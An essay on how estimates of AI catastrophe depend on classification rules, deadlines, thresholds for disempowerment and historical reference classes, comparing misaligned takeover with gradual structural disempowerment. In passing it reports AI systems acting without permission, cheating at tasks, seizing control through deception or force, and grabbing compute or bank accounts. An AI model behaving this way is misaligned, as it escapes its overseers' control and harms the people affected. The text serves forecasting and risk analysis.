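Misalignment looks like the larger danger when catastrophes are classified by proximate cause, but structural causes look three times as large as misalignment when catastrophes are classified by root cause. Two people could therefore publish opposite rankings even if they agree about what will happen.

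In the last row, solving alignment would remove 25 points of risk and solving competition would remove 30. These add up to 55 points, more than the total risk of 40, because the 15 points of shared cases are counted twice. Those cases need both problems to occur, so solving either one would prevent them.

How much risk a remedy removes also depends on which problem people solve first. Solving alignment first removes 25 of the 40 points, and solving competition can then remove only the remaining 15. Solving competition first removes 30, and solving alignment can then remove only the remaining 10. So before anyone has solved either problem, one researcher can truthfully say that solving alignment would prevent most of the risk, and another can say the same of competition.

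These calculations assume that a world saved from one catastrophe is then safe, whereas Critch expects many such worlds to suffer the other one later. In the example, 75% of possible worlds have no catastrophe involving misalignment, but a fifth of those, or 15% of all worlds, still end in a structural one. If the 25% of worlds that alignment rescues face the same rate, another 5% of all worlds end in structural catastrophe, so solving alignment lowers the total risk to 20% rather than 15%. The rate might be higher in the rescued worlds, since many of them already had the intense competition that led to the unsafe release.

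### Barak's scenario families

Real descriptions of catastrophe are messier than this example. In July 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, published an essay with five families of scenarios in which AI turns out very badly (Barak, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*): catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, concentration of power among a few people, a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many factors combine. Barak says the families can overlap. He gives no probabilities, but he guesses that a bad outcome would be a hot mess.

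His example of a hot mess begins with job losses that people blame on AI. Public opposition slows data centre construction, computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their most lucrative customers. After terrorists use AI in a serious attack, the US government restricts new models to the laboratories and national security agencies. Rumours spread about what these models can do, partly because one or two have acted in the outside world without permission. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

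Such a strike is a war if classified by its proximate cause. Its root cause could be the job losses, the public reaction or the rivalry between the two countries, depending on how far back one goes. Several remedies might have worked. Better alignment would have prevented the unauthorised actions and some of the rumours, though perhaps not the arms race. Preventing the terrorist attack might have kept the models in public use, and a treaty might have stopped the strike even if everything before it had still happened. A misaligned system is involved, but the strike does not count as a misaligned takeover under any of the rules.

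Barak's account of software security is simpler but still fits two headings. He places cyberattacks under misuse, and an attacker would be the immediate cause. But he explains that companies neglect security because a flaw does them no harm until someone exploits it, and even then the harm often falls on others. An estimator who classifies by root cause would therefore call a catastrophic attack structural.

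Barak's misalignment family has a similar overlap. He thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning they may cheat at a task or misunderstand it but do not secretly pursue an unrelated goal. He warns that this could still do great harm as people use AI for higher-stakes work. If a hospital system or an army failed in this way, the model's behaviour would be the direct cause, but people might have given the model that job because of the same pressures that drive gradual disempowerment.

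Classifying by proximate cause gives the most consistent answers in these cases, because people can usually agree on the last decisive step. This rule is also the most likely to make structural risk look small, since competition seldom causes the final damage directly. The remedy rule is more useful for deciding what to do, as long as nobody adds the resulting estimates together.

A remedy for one risk can also increase another. Barak notes that restricting powerful models to governments and trusted organisations would make misuse harder but concentrate power. If such a restriction removed 6 points of misuse risk and added 4 points of power-grab risk, its net benefit would be only 2 points, which is a poor guide to the size of either risk.

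### Attempts to cover every case

Critch and Russell tried to make their taxonomy exhaustive. They borrowed the idea from fault tree analysis, in which engineers work through a series of yes-or-no questions so that every possible failure has a category. They first ask whether a unified group is primarily accountable for the technology. If so, they then ask whether it expected a major impact, whether it expected a substantial risk, whether it intended harm and whether it acted for a state.

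The answers lead to six types of risk: diffusion of responsibility, bigger-than-expected impacts, worse-than-expected impacts, wilful indifference, criminal weaponization and state weaponization. The production web is their example of diffused responsibility. They include that type partly as a hedge, because the other five depend on the intentions of a technology's creators, and a group of companies may have no common intention.

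Every catastrophe should fit somewhere in this tree, but the tree can't separate misalignment from structural causes because none of its questions is about the AI system's goals. A misaligned takeover could be classed as "bigger than expected" if a research prototype escaped, "worse than expected" if a company had thought its product was safe, or wilful indifference if the company knew about the danger and released the system for profit. Critch and Russell acknowledge that covering every case doesn't make a taxonomy useful.

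The question about accountability can also be hard to answer. If five companies are racing and one releases the system that takes over, that company seems accountable. But if another company would have released a similar system a month later, the danger would have been much the same whatever the first company did, which is how Zwetsloot and Dafoe recognise a structural risk.

Critch and Tsimerman sort catastrophes that kill all or nearly all people by who, if anyone, intended to kill. Their categories, in order, are nobody, states, institutions, individuals and AI. They suggest placing each scenario in the earliest category that fits, which makes the categories mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added. Under this rule, a catastrophe in which both a government and an AI system intended to kill would count under states. An estimator who put AI first would get a higher figure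 for AI and a lower one for states from the same forecast.

Chin instead describes each risk along seven dimensions, including intent and linearity. This can show that a harm was both unintended and caused by many actors, which a single label would not. Anyone estimating one probability for each route would still have to decide where to count cases that involve both.

### Where human power grabs belong

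Researchers on both sides also count catastrophes in which people use AI to seize or keep power as part of their own category. A coup resembles a misaligned takeover because an identifiable actor takes control against other people's will. But a structural process, such as the self-reinforcing commercial advantages that Saeri and colleagues' panel described, may have made the coup possible.

Barak keeps concentrated power separate and describes two ways it could happen. In one, AI makes a small group so rich that it becomes a permanent ruling class. In the other, bad actors use AI to turn democracies into authoritarian states. He thinks the ruling class could not last in a working democracy, because voters in economic pain would force the government to respond. If he is right, a permanent ruling class would require democracy to fail, so even estimates for these two scenarios would overlap.

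The three rules classify power grabs differently. Under the proximate-cause rule, the person who gives the orders is responsible, but under the root-cause rule, the catastrophe may have begun when ministries and armies replaced their staff with AI to save money. Barak, like Greenblatt, worries that these AI systems would not resist improper orders the way human officials can.

An aligned AI might stop a coup by refusing to take part, but Barak doubts that refusal would be dependable, because an AI in a classified setting may know too little to recognise a power grab, and there will be pressure to supply the military with models that refuse less. Solving alignment could therefore make a misaligned takeover less likely but a human one more likely. Barak would rather give strong AI to the bodies that oversee governments, the press and ordinary citizens.

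How a scenario is categorized can change which route looks more likely. Suppose someone gives 10% to misaligned takeover, 12% to power grabs by people and 3% to everyone losing power, with no overlap. Takeover leads by 22% to 3% if the power grabs count as takeovers, but the structural route leads by 15% to 10% if they count as structural. Davidson's guess that everyone losing power is ten times less likely than the alternatives depends partly on counting concentrated power as one of those alternatives.

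The clearest solution is to estimate the probability of human power grabs separately, although an oligarchy that nobody planned might still count as structural. Responsibility also comes in degrees. A reader of *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggested borrowing the law's distinctions between intent, known side effects, recklessness, negligence and accident. A general who orders a coup acts with intent, while a company that knowingly risks using an unsafe system to keep up with its rivals is reckless.

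### Questions to ask before adding or comparing figures

- Do the definitions exclude each other? An exclusion clause, or a word like "additional", can make it safe to add two figures from the same person. Without one, the total could be anything from the larger figure to the sum of the two, or 30% to 55% in the example above.
- Does one figure leave out worlds in which the other catastrophe has already happened? Critch's 50% does, so nobody should add it to Greenblatt's 40% for takeover and get 90%. If Critch's 77% for worlds that avoid loss of control applied to Greenblatt's remaining 60%, the structural risk would be 46% and the total 86%, and even that treats Greenblatt's takeovers as if they were all extinctions.
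- How far back does each estimator look for a cause? If one stops at the system that did the damage and the other goes back to the race, their rankings may differ only because they classify the shared cases differently.
- Does the figure describe what would happen, or what a remedy would prevent? Figures for remedies can overlap even when the catastrophes don't, and they depend on whether the remedy includes getting people to use it.
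- Where do human power grabs go? If one estimator counts them as structural and another leaves them out, a large gap between their figures may have nothing to do with gradual disempowerment.

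## How the date and the threshold change the estimate

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). This estimate is clearer than most because it gives both an outcome and a deadline. Many people give only a "p(doom)", which some use to mean extinction and others use to include the collapse of civilisation, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. Hubinger's figure is still ambiguous, because it could mean that everyone will be dead within ten years or that by then nobody will be able to prevent extinction. The difference between these readings is small for a fast takeover but can be very large for gradual disempowerment.

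### Four dates

An estimate could refer to any of these dates:

- when human influence starts to fall
- the point of no return
- when the loss becomes evident
- when people die or lose the last of their influence

A takeover is an event, so survivors could name the day on which AI systems seized the government or the armed forces, and the loss would be evident at about that time.

Gradual disempowerment may have no such day. In its milder form, people keep plenty of money while AI makes a growing share of the decisions, and economic growth hides the change. Kulveit and colleagues also sketch a path, inspired by economic simulations, on which wages rise in the early years of automation and then collapse before it is complete, so a government that relied on wages as a warning would see no sign of trouble at first. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that people may never notice a loss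 of influence over culture, because culture shapes the values they would use to judge the loss.

Much of the dispute about gradual disempowerment is about whether people will notice they are losing power before the loss becomes irreversible. Those who expect institutions to adapt assume people will notice in time. If people notice only afterwards, public alarm will come too late to help.

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that anyone trying to prevent a takeover should care about the point of no return, which could come years before the takeover. In one of his examples, which would fit the slow route equally well, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that nobody can win the political fight to slow them down. In another, AI persuasion tools polarise politics so much that governments cannot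 take the risk seriously.

A reader objected that a point of no return depends on the means of prevention. It might be too late for a new regulation but not for a general strike. Kokotajlo agreed, and explained that he meant the date by which a particular group has lost most of the influence it has now. He also accepts that this influence may fade over several years and may already be declining. Forecasters therefore need to agree on which means of prevention to consider before they can compare dates. This problem affects both routes, but a takeover also has a later event that everyone can date.

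Critch dates the point of no return separately from the last deaths, so his estimates show how much the choice of date matters. His answers to four questions would be roughly as follows, with some given as ranges because he doesn't date the last fifth of either risk precisely.

| Question | Loss of control | Industrial dehumanization |
|---|---|---|
| Will extinction be unavoidable by 2030? | 28% | 0–10% |
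| Will everyone be dead by 2040? | 28–35% | 0–10% |
| Will extinction be unavoidable by 2040? | 28–35% | 40–50% |
| Will everyone be dead by 2050? | about 35% | about 50% |

The same beliefs would lead Critch to give different answers to two survey questions. Loss of control would look by far the larger danger if he were asked about deaths by 2040, but industrial dehumanization would if he were asked what will be unavoidable by then.

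### What a deadline leaves out

Suppose the chance of passing the point of no return is 1% every year. The total is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10% over 10 years, and

1 − 0.99⁷⁵ ≈ 53% over 75 years.

One forecaster could publish 10% and another 53% without disagreeing about anything.

A delay between the point of no return and the visible loss makes a short deadline even more misleading. If the loss takes 20 years to become evident, the probability of an evident loss within 75 years is about 42%, not far below the 53% without a delay. The probability of an evident loss within ten years is zero, although there is a 10% chance that nobody can prevent the loss by then. If a takeover followed its point of no return within months, the delay would lower the 75-year and ten-year probabilities very little.

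The yearly risk probably would not be constant. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, distinguishes risks that recur every year, such as an asteroid strike, from risks attached to a single event, such as the chance that a particular strike kills everyone. Misaligned takeover may be closer to a single-event risk, arising when the first systems capable of it are built, although each new generation of AI could bring another such risk. The yearly risk from gradual disempowerment probably starts near zero, because people still do most of the work, and rises as AI replaces them. It would fall again if people won lasting protection.

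These patterns can produce the same long-term total with very different short-term risks. All three forecasts below give 53% over 75 years.

| Pattern of risk | First 10 years | 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 10% | 53% |
| A single gamble in year 5 | 53% | 53% |
| Nothing for 10 years, then just under 1.2% a year | 0% | 53% |

Converting an estimate for 2100 into one for 2035, or the reverse, requires knowing how the forecaster spreads the risk over time. Longer deadlines can also bring opposing forecasters' estimates closer together, as they did for the sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

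### What people would lose

A threshold for disempowerment depends on what kind of power people have lost. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Domination means that AI has illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach also has power over the players, but doesn't disempower them, because they accept that power and benefit from it. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives, with enough food, a home and the company of others. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation.

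AI can gain power without people losing any. A researcher who becomes rich by curing cancer can do more, and so can the patients. Bales therefore rejects the simple argument that humans must become powerless if AI becomes powerful. Someone who expects disempowerment has to explain how AI would take resources that people need, gain control over people or steer civilisation without them.

Predicting a more extreme loss requires more assumptions. An AI system with limited goals has little reason to take everything or to direct all of civilisation. Incapacitation and disenfranchisement are most plausible if some systems have vast, long-term goals, and Bales considers it speculative to expect such systems. Domination might not last, because AI gains from controlling people only while it needs their labour or their resistance could threaten it. If it became much more capable, it might leave them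 alone. An estimate of domination by 2050 could therefore include cases that are over by 2100.

Bales is writing about AI systems that actively seize power, so these doubts don't fully apply to gradual disempowerment. Many systems with limited goals might together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to, which is close to a structural catastrophe. Bales mentions this possibility but doesn't examine it, because interactions among so many systems would need a separate paper.

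### Where to set the threshold

One possible threshold for disempowerment is a share of income or wealth. Wages have stayed at around 60% of US economic output for over a century, so a fall to 10% would be unmistakable. But under a threshold based on wages alone, a society whose people lived comfortably on income from shares would count as disempowered.

The ability to change government policy is closer to what most people mean by influence, but it is harder to measure because elections could continue after officials had stopped making real decisions. The threshold also needs a baseline, since billions of people have little influence over policy today, as one respondent to the 2026 summit survey hinted.

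Another test of disempowerment is whether people could replace an AI system over several years if they wanted to. This is better than asking whether they could shut it down, because people could not switch off the world's electricity tomorrow without many deaths, yet nobody concludes that electricity has disempowered them.

Physical survival is the easiest threshold to check, but it misses the most cases. The table applies all four thresholds to some hard cases, considering humanity as a whole. "Yes" means the case counts as a catastrophe under that threshold.

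| Case | Humans receive under 10% of income | No human can change policy | People cannot phase AI out | Everyone is dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable dependence: people own the companies and choose their governments, but could never again feed themselves without AI | No | No | Yes | No |
| Voluntary handover: an informed majority gives AI permanent control in return for a small allowance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
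| Control by a few: one person rules through obedient AI and owns nearly everything | No | No | No | No |
| A small corner: people govern Earth well while AI controls the rest of the galaxy | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The dictatorship doesn't count under any of the four, because the dictator is human. Bales likewise doesn't count rule by one person as disenfranchisement, because humanity still shapes civilisation if one person does. Bales instead treats such a seizure of power as a different form of disempowerment. A threshold for humanity as a whole can therefore exclude a catastrophe for nearly everyone. To include such cases, a forecaster could ask about the income or influence of the poorest 90% of people.

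Voluntary handover is a difficult case because consent may not last. Bales notes that if people made a plan and AI carried it out after they were gone, humanity would in a sense still be directing events. But the children of those who voted for a handover never agreed to it, and AI may have shaped the voters' opinions. It is simpler to ask whether people alive at the deadline could undo the arrangement than whether an earlier generation chose it freely.

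Comfortable dependence counts only under the shutdown threshold, and it may not be a catastrophe if people still make the important decisions. In the last case, Bales would say that humanity is largely disenfranchised because it has no say in what happens across the galaxy, but leaves open whether this is disempowerment, which depends partly on whether the outcome is bad. Forecasters can avoid that question by first estimating how likely the arrangement is and then saying separately how bad they think it would be.

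### Greenblatt's definition of extinction

Ryan Greenblatt gives an unusually precise definition of extinction in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He counts an outcome as extinction if every human in this universe is dead within 300 years of an AI takeover and because of it. He excludes cases in which people make an informed decision to stop existing or to change themselves into something very inhuman. If AI later simulates new humans with no real connection to those alive today, that does not count as survival.

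Greenblatt's definition allows 300 years so that it includes a slow death after a quick takeover. The takeover must cause the extinction, which rules out an unrelated asteroid strike. He counts people as dead if their minds are changed so thoroughly against their will that they become someone else, but not if they are copied into a computer with their consent.

He estimates that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction, and that about half of the people alive at the time would die on average. Combined with his roughly 40% for takeover, this gives

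40% × 25% = 10% for extinction, and

40% × 50% = 20% as the average share of people who would die.

Greenblatt's forecast can therefore appear as 40%, 20% or 10%. The 10% figure is close to Hubinger's, but it covers the period up to three centuries after the takeover, while Hubinger's covers only the next decade.

Greenblatt gives extinction a lower probability than takeover because he thinks keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of AI's eventual resources, so even a slight wish to do so could be enough. A reader put the chance that AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. On that view, a takeover would very probably end in extinction, so using extinction rather than takeover as the threshold would hardly change the estimate.

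Greenblatt's definition doesn't apply directly to gradual disempowerment, because there is no takeover from which to count the 300 years. An estimate for gradual disempowerment needs a calendar date instead.

### Forecasting questions and indices

Some forecasting questions try to replace vague words with events that people can check. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* comes from a Forecasting Research Institute study that looked for good indicators of catastrophic AI risk. The answer is yes if AI systems cross any one of several thresholds in a single country, such as cutting off 1% of the population from a substantial part of their money for a year, or stopping 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election. Other thresholds cover travel, internet access, housing and jobs.

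A judge could probably settle this question from news reports and official figures, but the outcome it describes is much milder than permanent disempowerment. UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime, which is about 1% of the population if each account belonged to a different person. Many of those freezes may have been much shorter than the question requires, however. It is also unclear when AI is "responsible", since a government might order a travel ban and use software only to enforce it. One commenter thought most people would expect "disempowerment" to mean something closer to AI taking over a national government.

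The probability on Manifold was 34%, but very few people had traded. On Metaculus, the combined forecast of 16 people was 7.9% for the question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* With so few participants, neither figure is good evidence of how likely the event is, let alone of how likely humans are to lose influence permanently.

Manifold's related question, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?*, covers attempts by developers to disable an expensive system after it has, for example, taken large amounts of computing power or opened a bank account without permission. This is also fairly easy to check, but an attempted shutdown could show that people have noticed the danger and still have control, so a "yes" would not necessarily mean that disempowerment had come closer.

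Researchers have also proposed continuous measures. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws as a sign of whether people can understand them. They don't say how far any of these could go before human influence was in serious danger. Counting AI's decisions would also require a rule for cases where a manager approves an AI's recommendation. More generally, Sienicki and Sienicki point out that nobody can calculate the gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to control them, because neither has an agreed unit of measurement.

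Sahoo goes further and proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index, a weighted average of four scores:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity.

Production is the share of widely consumed culture that people create. Selection is the share of decisions about what reaches an audience that are made by people. Participation is how much people deal with one another instead of with AI. Diversity compares the variety of AI-made or AI-selected culture with the variety of what people produced before. The weights on these four measures add up to 1, and each country or region sets its own through citizens' assemblies.

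Those weights can determine the result. Suppose a country scores 0.3 for production, 0.2 for selection, 0.6 for participation and 0.9 for diversity. With equal weights, its index is 0.50. If selection gets a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the index is 0.32. If diversity gets the 0.7 instead, it is 0.74. Local weights may be right for democratic policy, but a forecasting question would need fixed weights, set in advance, because otherwise a country could raise its score by changing them.

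Sahoo would also require a review whenever one of the scores falls by more than a set amount within a year. If that amount were 5 percentage points, a score could fall 4 points a year for a decade, losing 40 points, without triggering a review. A rule meant to catch gradual disempowerment should compare each year's score with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous year's score.

### A model question

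No one can confirm by a deadline that a loss is permanent, so a usable question has to specify how long the loss must have lasted. It also needs someone to judge the answer. *AI safety forecasting questions (2023)* suggests a "resolution council" for questions that no official statistic can settle. With both changes, a question about gradual disempowerment could read as follows.

What is the probability that, on 1 January 2100, people will be unable to take back control of major institutions from AI, even though AI never seized that control?

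- The test is an imagined order from governments that represent at least 80% of the world's population. It requires people to make the final decisions in courts, armed forces, central banks and the 100 largest companies, with real power to reject AI's advice. People are unable to take back control if the order would not take effect within ten years, or if carrying it out would kill more than 1% of the population.
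- People must have been unable to take back control since at least 1 January 2090.
- The answer is no if any person or small group could make the change. That would be a human power grab and needs its own question.
- The answer is also no if AI systems gained their position mainly through force or deception that their developers did not intend. That would be a misaligned takeover.
- A voluntary handover counts if people alive in 2100 cannot undo it.
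- Human extinction before 2100 counts if people had already lost control in this way when the deaths began, even if they had lost it less than ten years earlier.
- A council of 15 people decides by at least ten votes. Forecasters agree on its first members and on how to replace them before giving their estimates.

The council would still have to judge what would happen after an order that people might never give. By 2100 its members might rely on AI for advice, and if everyone were dead there would be no council. These problems make the question hard to settle, but its meaning is still clear. If one forecaster answers 30% and another 3%, they might disagree about whether AI will run these institutions by 2090, whether it will get there without a takeover, or whether people could still make it give up control. They cannot be disagreeing about whether a dictatorship counts or whether comfort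 makes up for lost control.

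## Historical cases of displacement as base rates

A forecaster could start answering a question like the one above with a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. To estimate the chance that a new restaurant will survive its first year, for example, a forecaster can start with the share of new restaurants that do and then adjust for its location and cook. Psychologists have found that people who start this way usually forecast better than people who reason only from the details of the case.

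Superhuman AI has no past cases, so a forecaster has to choose past events that resemble its arrival in some way. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) is the most systematic attempt to do this, and it won a second prize in an AI essay contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy.

### Six reference classes

Freitas-Groff estimated the probability that superhuman AI causes human extinction within 50 years of its arrival, and the share of humanity's resources that it comes to control in that time. The table gives his weighted average for each reference class.

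| Reference class | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| A newly intelligent species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | – |

For the first class, he looked mainly at large animal species, about half of which died out soon after humans reached their part of the world. He gave half the weight to the possibility that AI would change the world no faster than a new species does, which would mean almost no effect in 50 years. He gave the other half to the possibility that AI's speed depends on how much computing it does, in which case 50 years would be long enough for the full effect.

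The class of other proposed causes includes asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. For most of these, he multiplied a yearly probability by 50. The highest figure, 0.056%, is for a bioterrorist attack that kills everyone.

No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the observed rate for earlier inventions is zero. Freitas-Groff avoided an estimate of exactly zero with a standard statistical formula. If n threatening inventions have caused no extinction, the estimate for the next one is

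1 ÷ (2n + 2).

With nine kinds of threatening invention, the formula gives 5%. This figure depends heavily on the formula's starting assumption that extinction is as likely as not, and he suggests treating the figure as an upper bound.

He puts little trust in the two remaining sources of extinction estimates. For defective products, he used the recall rates of American cars, drugs and meat, although faults in these products are a poor guide to faults in a superintelligence. For the record of AI systems to date, he extrapolated from a handful of deaths to eight billion, and none of the statistical curves he tried fitted the data.

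The control estimates come from quite different facts. Two are shares: government spending is about 44% of US economic output, and corporations hold roughly 54% of the world's assets. For inventions, he used the probability that a major one transforms the world. For AI, he extended forecasts of how much work machines will automate. His 30.5% average for the AI class is wrong, because it is below the lowest estimate in the class, 34.3%. The weights probably don't add up to 1, so his overall average for control is probably somewhat too low.

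Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the newly intelligent species, followed by the other extinction threats. Depending on how he combined the classes, the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The arithmetic mean is about 4%, while the geometric mean, which gives small estimates much more weight, is about 0.03%. The probability that AI would control current human resources ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. He offers these figures as a starting point, and a comment in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* puts his own final estimates higher.

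### Why control comes out higher than extinction

Part of the reason is that history contains many transformations but no human extinctions. Newly powerful species and organisations have often taken a large share of the available resources, but killing every member of a widespread species is hard. Automation forecasts also suggest that AI will do much of the work people do now.

But the extinction figure is a probability, whereas the control figure is mostly a share. A control figure of 20% needn't mean a 20% chance of catastrophe, just as Christiano's "10% doominess" needn't mean a 10% chance. Freitas-Groff told a reader that the 5–60% describes how much of the future's value will depend on what AI systems do. People could still direct those systems. A democracy with a fully automated economy would score very high on this measure. Corporations similarly hold over half the world's assets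 but belong to people.

The 5–60% is therefore not an estimate of gradual disempowerment. Freitas-Groff expects the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, to lie between his two ranges. In his reply to the reader, he guessed that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of the future, though he called his terms rough and nebulous. He also thinks AI confining people to Earth by force or manipulation could be ten times as likely as extinction.

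Disempowerment should be more likely than extinction because it can leave people alive, but any estimate of how much more likely is still a guess. The figures also can't be divided between misaligned takeover and gradual disempowerment, because the reference class includes both animals that people hunted and animals that lost their land to farms.

In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62–80% of large animals died out, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where the animals had lived alongside humans or their ancestors for much longer. If this carries over to AI, a slow process should be less deadly than a sudden one. But the animals in Africa and Eurasia had many thousands of years to adapt, while people facing gradual disempowerment might have a few decades, although they can also pass laws.

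### Horses and Neanderthals

*The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that farms in the United States had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. The decline accelerated from about 3% a year before 1940 to 6% in the 1940s and 10% after 1950. Farmers could save money by switching to tractors, which cut the running costs of some jobs by up to half, according to a 1943 study in the South.

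Horses were displaced purely by competition, not hostility. They owned nothing, had no rights and depended on owners who no longer needed them. In 1940, about 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms were slaughtered for animal food. By 1956 the share was 49%, mostly for dogs and cats.

Farmer Mac's *Pasture Prime* describes horses as still common in the US, for work and for pleasure. They survive in large part because people like them. That makes them a useful case for studying what happens to beings whose labour has lost its value, though a poor one for studying loss of influence, because farm horses never had any control over how farms were run.

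Neanderthals look like a closer match, since they were intelligent and used much the same resources as modern humans. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after living in Europe and western Asia for around 400,000 years. In northwestern Europe, they overlapped with modern humans for some 7,000 years before disappearing, based on the dates in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026).

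Neanderthal extinction is hard to use as a base rate because nobody knows how far modern humans caused it. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) argued in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* that modern humans displaced Neanderthals from a shared niche. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (2019) used a model to show that Neanderthal groups may have been small enough to die out without competition. According to *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025), interbreeding during repeated small migrations could have absorbed them over 10,000 to 30,000 years. War and disease are also possible causes.

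Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 researchers to score possible causes of Neanderthal extinction from 0 to 6. Demographic causes such as small population size averaged 3.41, environmental causes 3.08 and competition with modern humans 2.40. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues have since found that harmful mutations did not build up in late Neanderthals over time, which weakens one of the demographic explanations, although small numbers could still have caused their extinction.

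Neanderthals might have disappeared through competition, conquest, bad luck or a merger with *Homo sapiens*. We don't know whether they had anything like allies among *Homo sapiens*, but some of them had children together, and many people alive today carry Neanderthal DNA. A reader suggested to Freitas-Groff that other human species were a better comparison than mammoths. He answered that of about 18 species in the human genus, perhaps one had died out because of *Homo sapiens*, which would be a rate of 6%. He considered the evidence too unclear to include the number, but it led him to give the species class more weight.

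### Colonised peoples

Colonisation is the clearest historical case of people losing control to others with better technology and organisation. It could be very fast. The Aztec capital fell in 1521, two years after Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico. The Aztecs lost their state, and disease and forced labour then killed a large part of the population. In outline, this conquest resembles a misaligned takeover. But Cortés had only a small force of Spaniards and relied on thousands of local soldiers, whose cities resented Aztec rule but might otherwise have sided with the Aztecs against him.

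The East India Company took longer and began with trade. It received its charter in 1600 and won the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, after it had built an army and defeated the local ruler. Indian bankers and soldiers helped it for their own reasons. This case comes closest to showing how ordinary commercial competition can turn into rule over a country, although the Company needed military victories to gain that rule.

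Colonial rule ended in India in 1947 and in most of Africa within the next few decades. But Aboriginal Australians have never recovered most of the land that British settlers began to seize in 1788, and Australian courts did not recognise their original title until 1992. One difference is that the British in India depended on Indian taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, who could withdraw their cooperation, while the settlers in Australia mainly wanted the land. If AI could replace human work entirely, people's position would be more like that of the Aboriginal Australians, though people would start with far more legal rights.

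Freitas-Groff considered using a projection that 90% of minority languages will die out, but left it out because the loss mostly reflects assimilation, and the speakers' descendants are still alive. Leaving it out is right for an estimate of extinction but would be wrong for an estimate of gradual disempowerment, because a people that gives up its language and institutions one family at a time is a fair example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear for humanity's culture.

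### Workers and aristocrats

He left out self-employment for the same reason. Before the Industrial Revolution almost everyone in the United States worked for themselves, and now about 10% do. Most people lost direct control over their working day and gained wages in exchange.

The change was much harsher for some trades. Britain's handloom weavers lost most of their work to power looms within a few decades in the first half of the nineteenth century, and few of them could vote. Competition drove the process, but the state used force to keep it going. When textile workers broke machines in protest, Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812.

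The weavers' descendants lived much better, which is why sceptics cite earlier automation as a reassuring precedent. British workers also gained political power, winning the vote and building trade unions in the same century that machines were spreading. In this case, the base rate for losing a trade was high, while the base rate for a whole working population losing its influence was close to zero. But factories still needed workers, so the case provides no base rate for a population that nobody needs.

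Britain's aristocracy lost much of its political power despite its wealth. The House of Lords could block most laws until 1911, when it gave up its veto after the government threatened to have the king create hundreds of new peers. Most hereditary peers lost their seats in 1999, though many of their families still have their estates. Aristocrats had property rights, lawyers and relatives in high office, but industrial fortunes and a wider electorate overtook them.

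This case partly supports both Davidson and Duvenaud. The law protected the aristocrats' comfort for generations, as Davidson would expect for people with capital, but did not preserve their control over the country. But the result depends on which aristocracy one picks. Russian nobles lost their land within months of the 1917 revolution, and many lost their lives.

### States that don't need their citizens' money

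A government with large oil revenues can pay its officials and soldiers without taxing its people much. Such states are the closest existing parallel to a state funded by AI, so they offer a test of how much of people's influence comes from being needed.

The evidence is mixed, and political scientists still disagree about how much damage oil does to democracy. Kuwait provides its citizens with public jobs and generous benefits, but its emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found its large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. The contrast suggests that democratic institutions are easier to keep than to build once oil money has arrived, which would favor existing democracies.

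In most of the Gulf monarchies, citizens never had much power over the government, so they may have lost the chance to gain it. No competitor replaced them and nobody conquered them. Migrant workers fill most private-sector jobs in several of these countries but have very few political rights, so being needed is clearly not enough to give people influence. Nor does not being needed always make people poor, since citizens whose labour the state could do without receive a comfortable income. But these rulers share a religion, a language and family ties with their citizens, and they still need human soldiers to stay in power.

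### How much the animal cases matter

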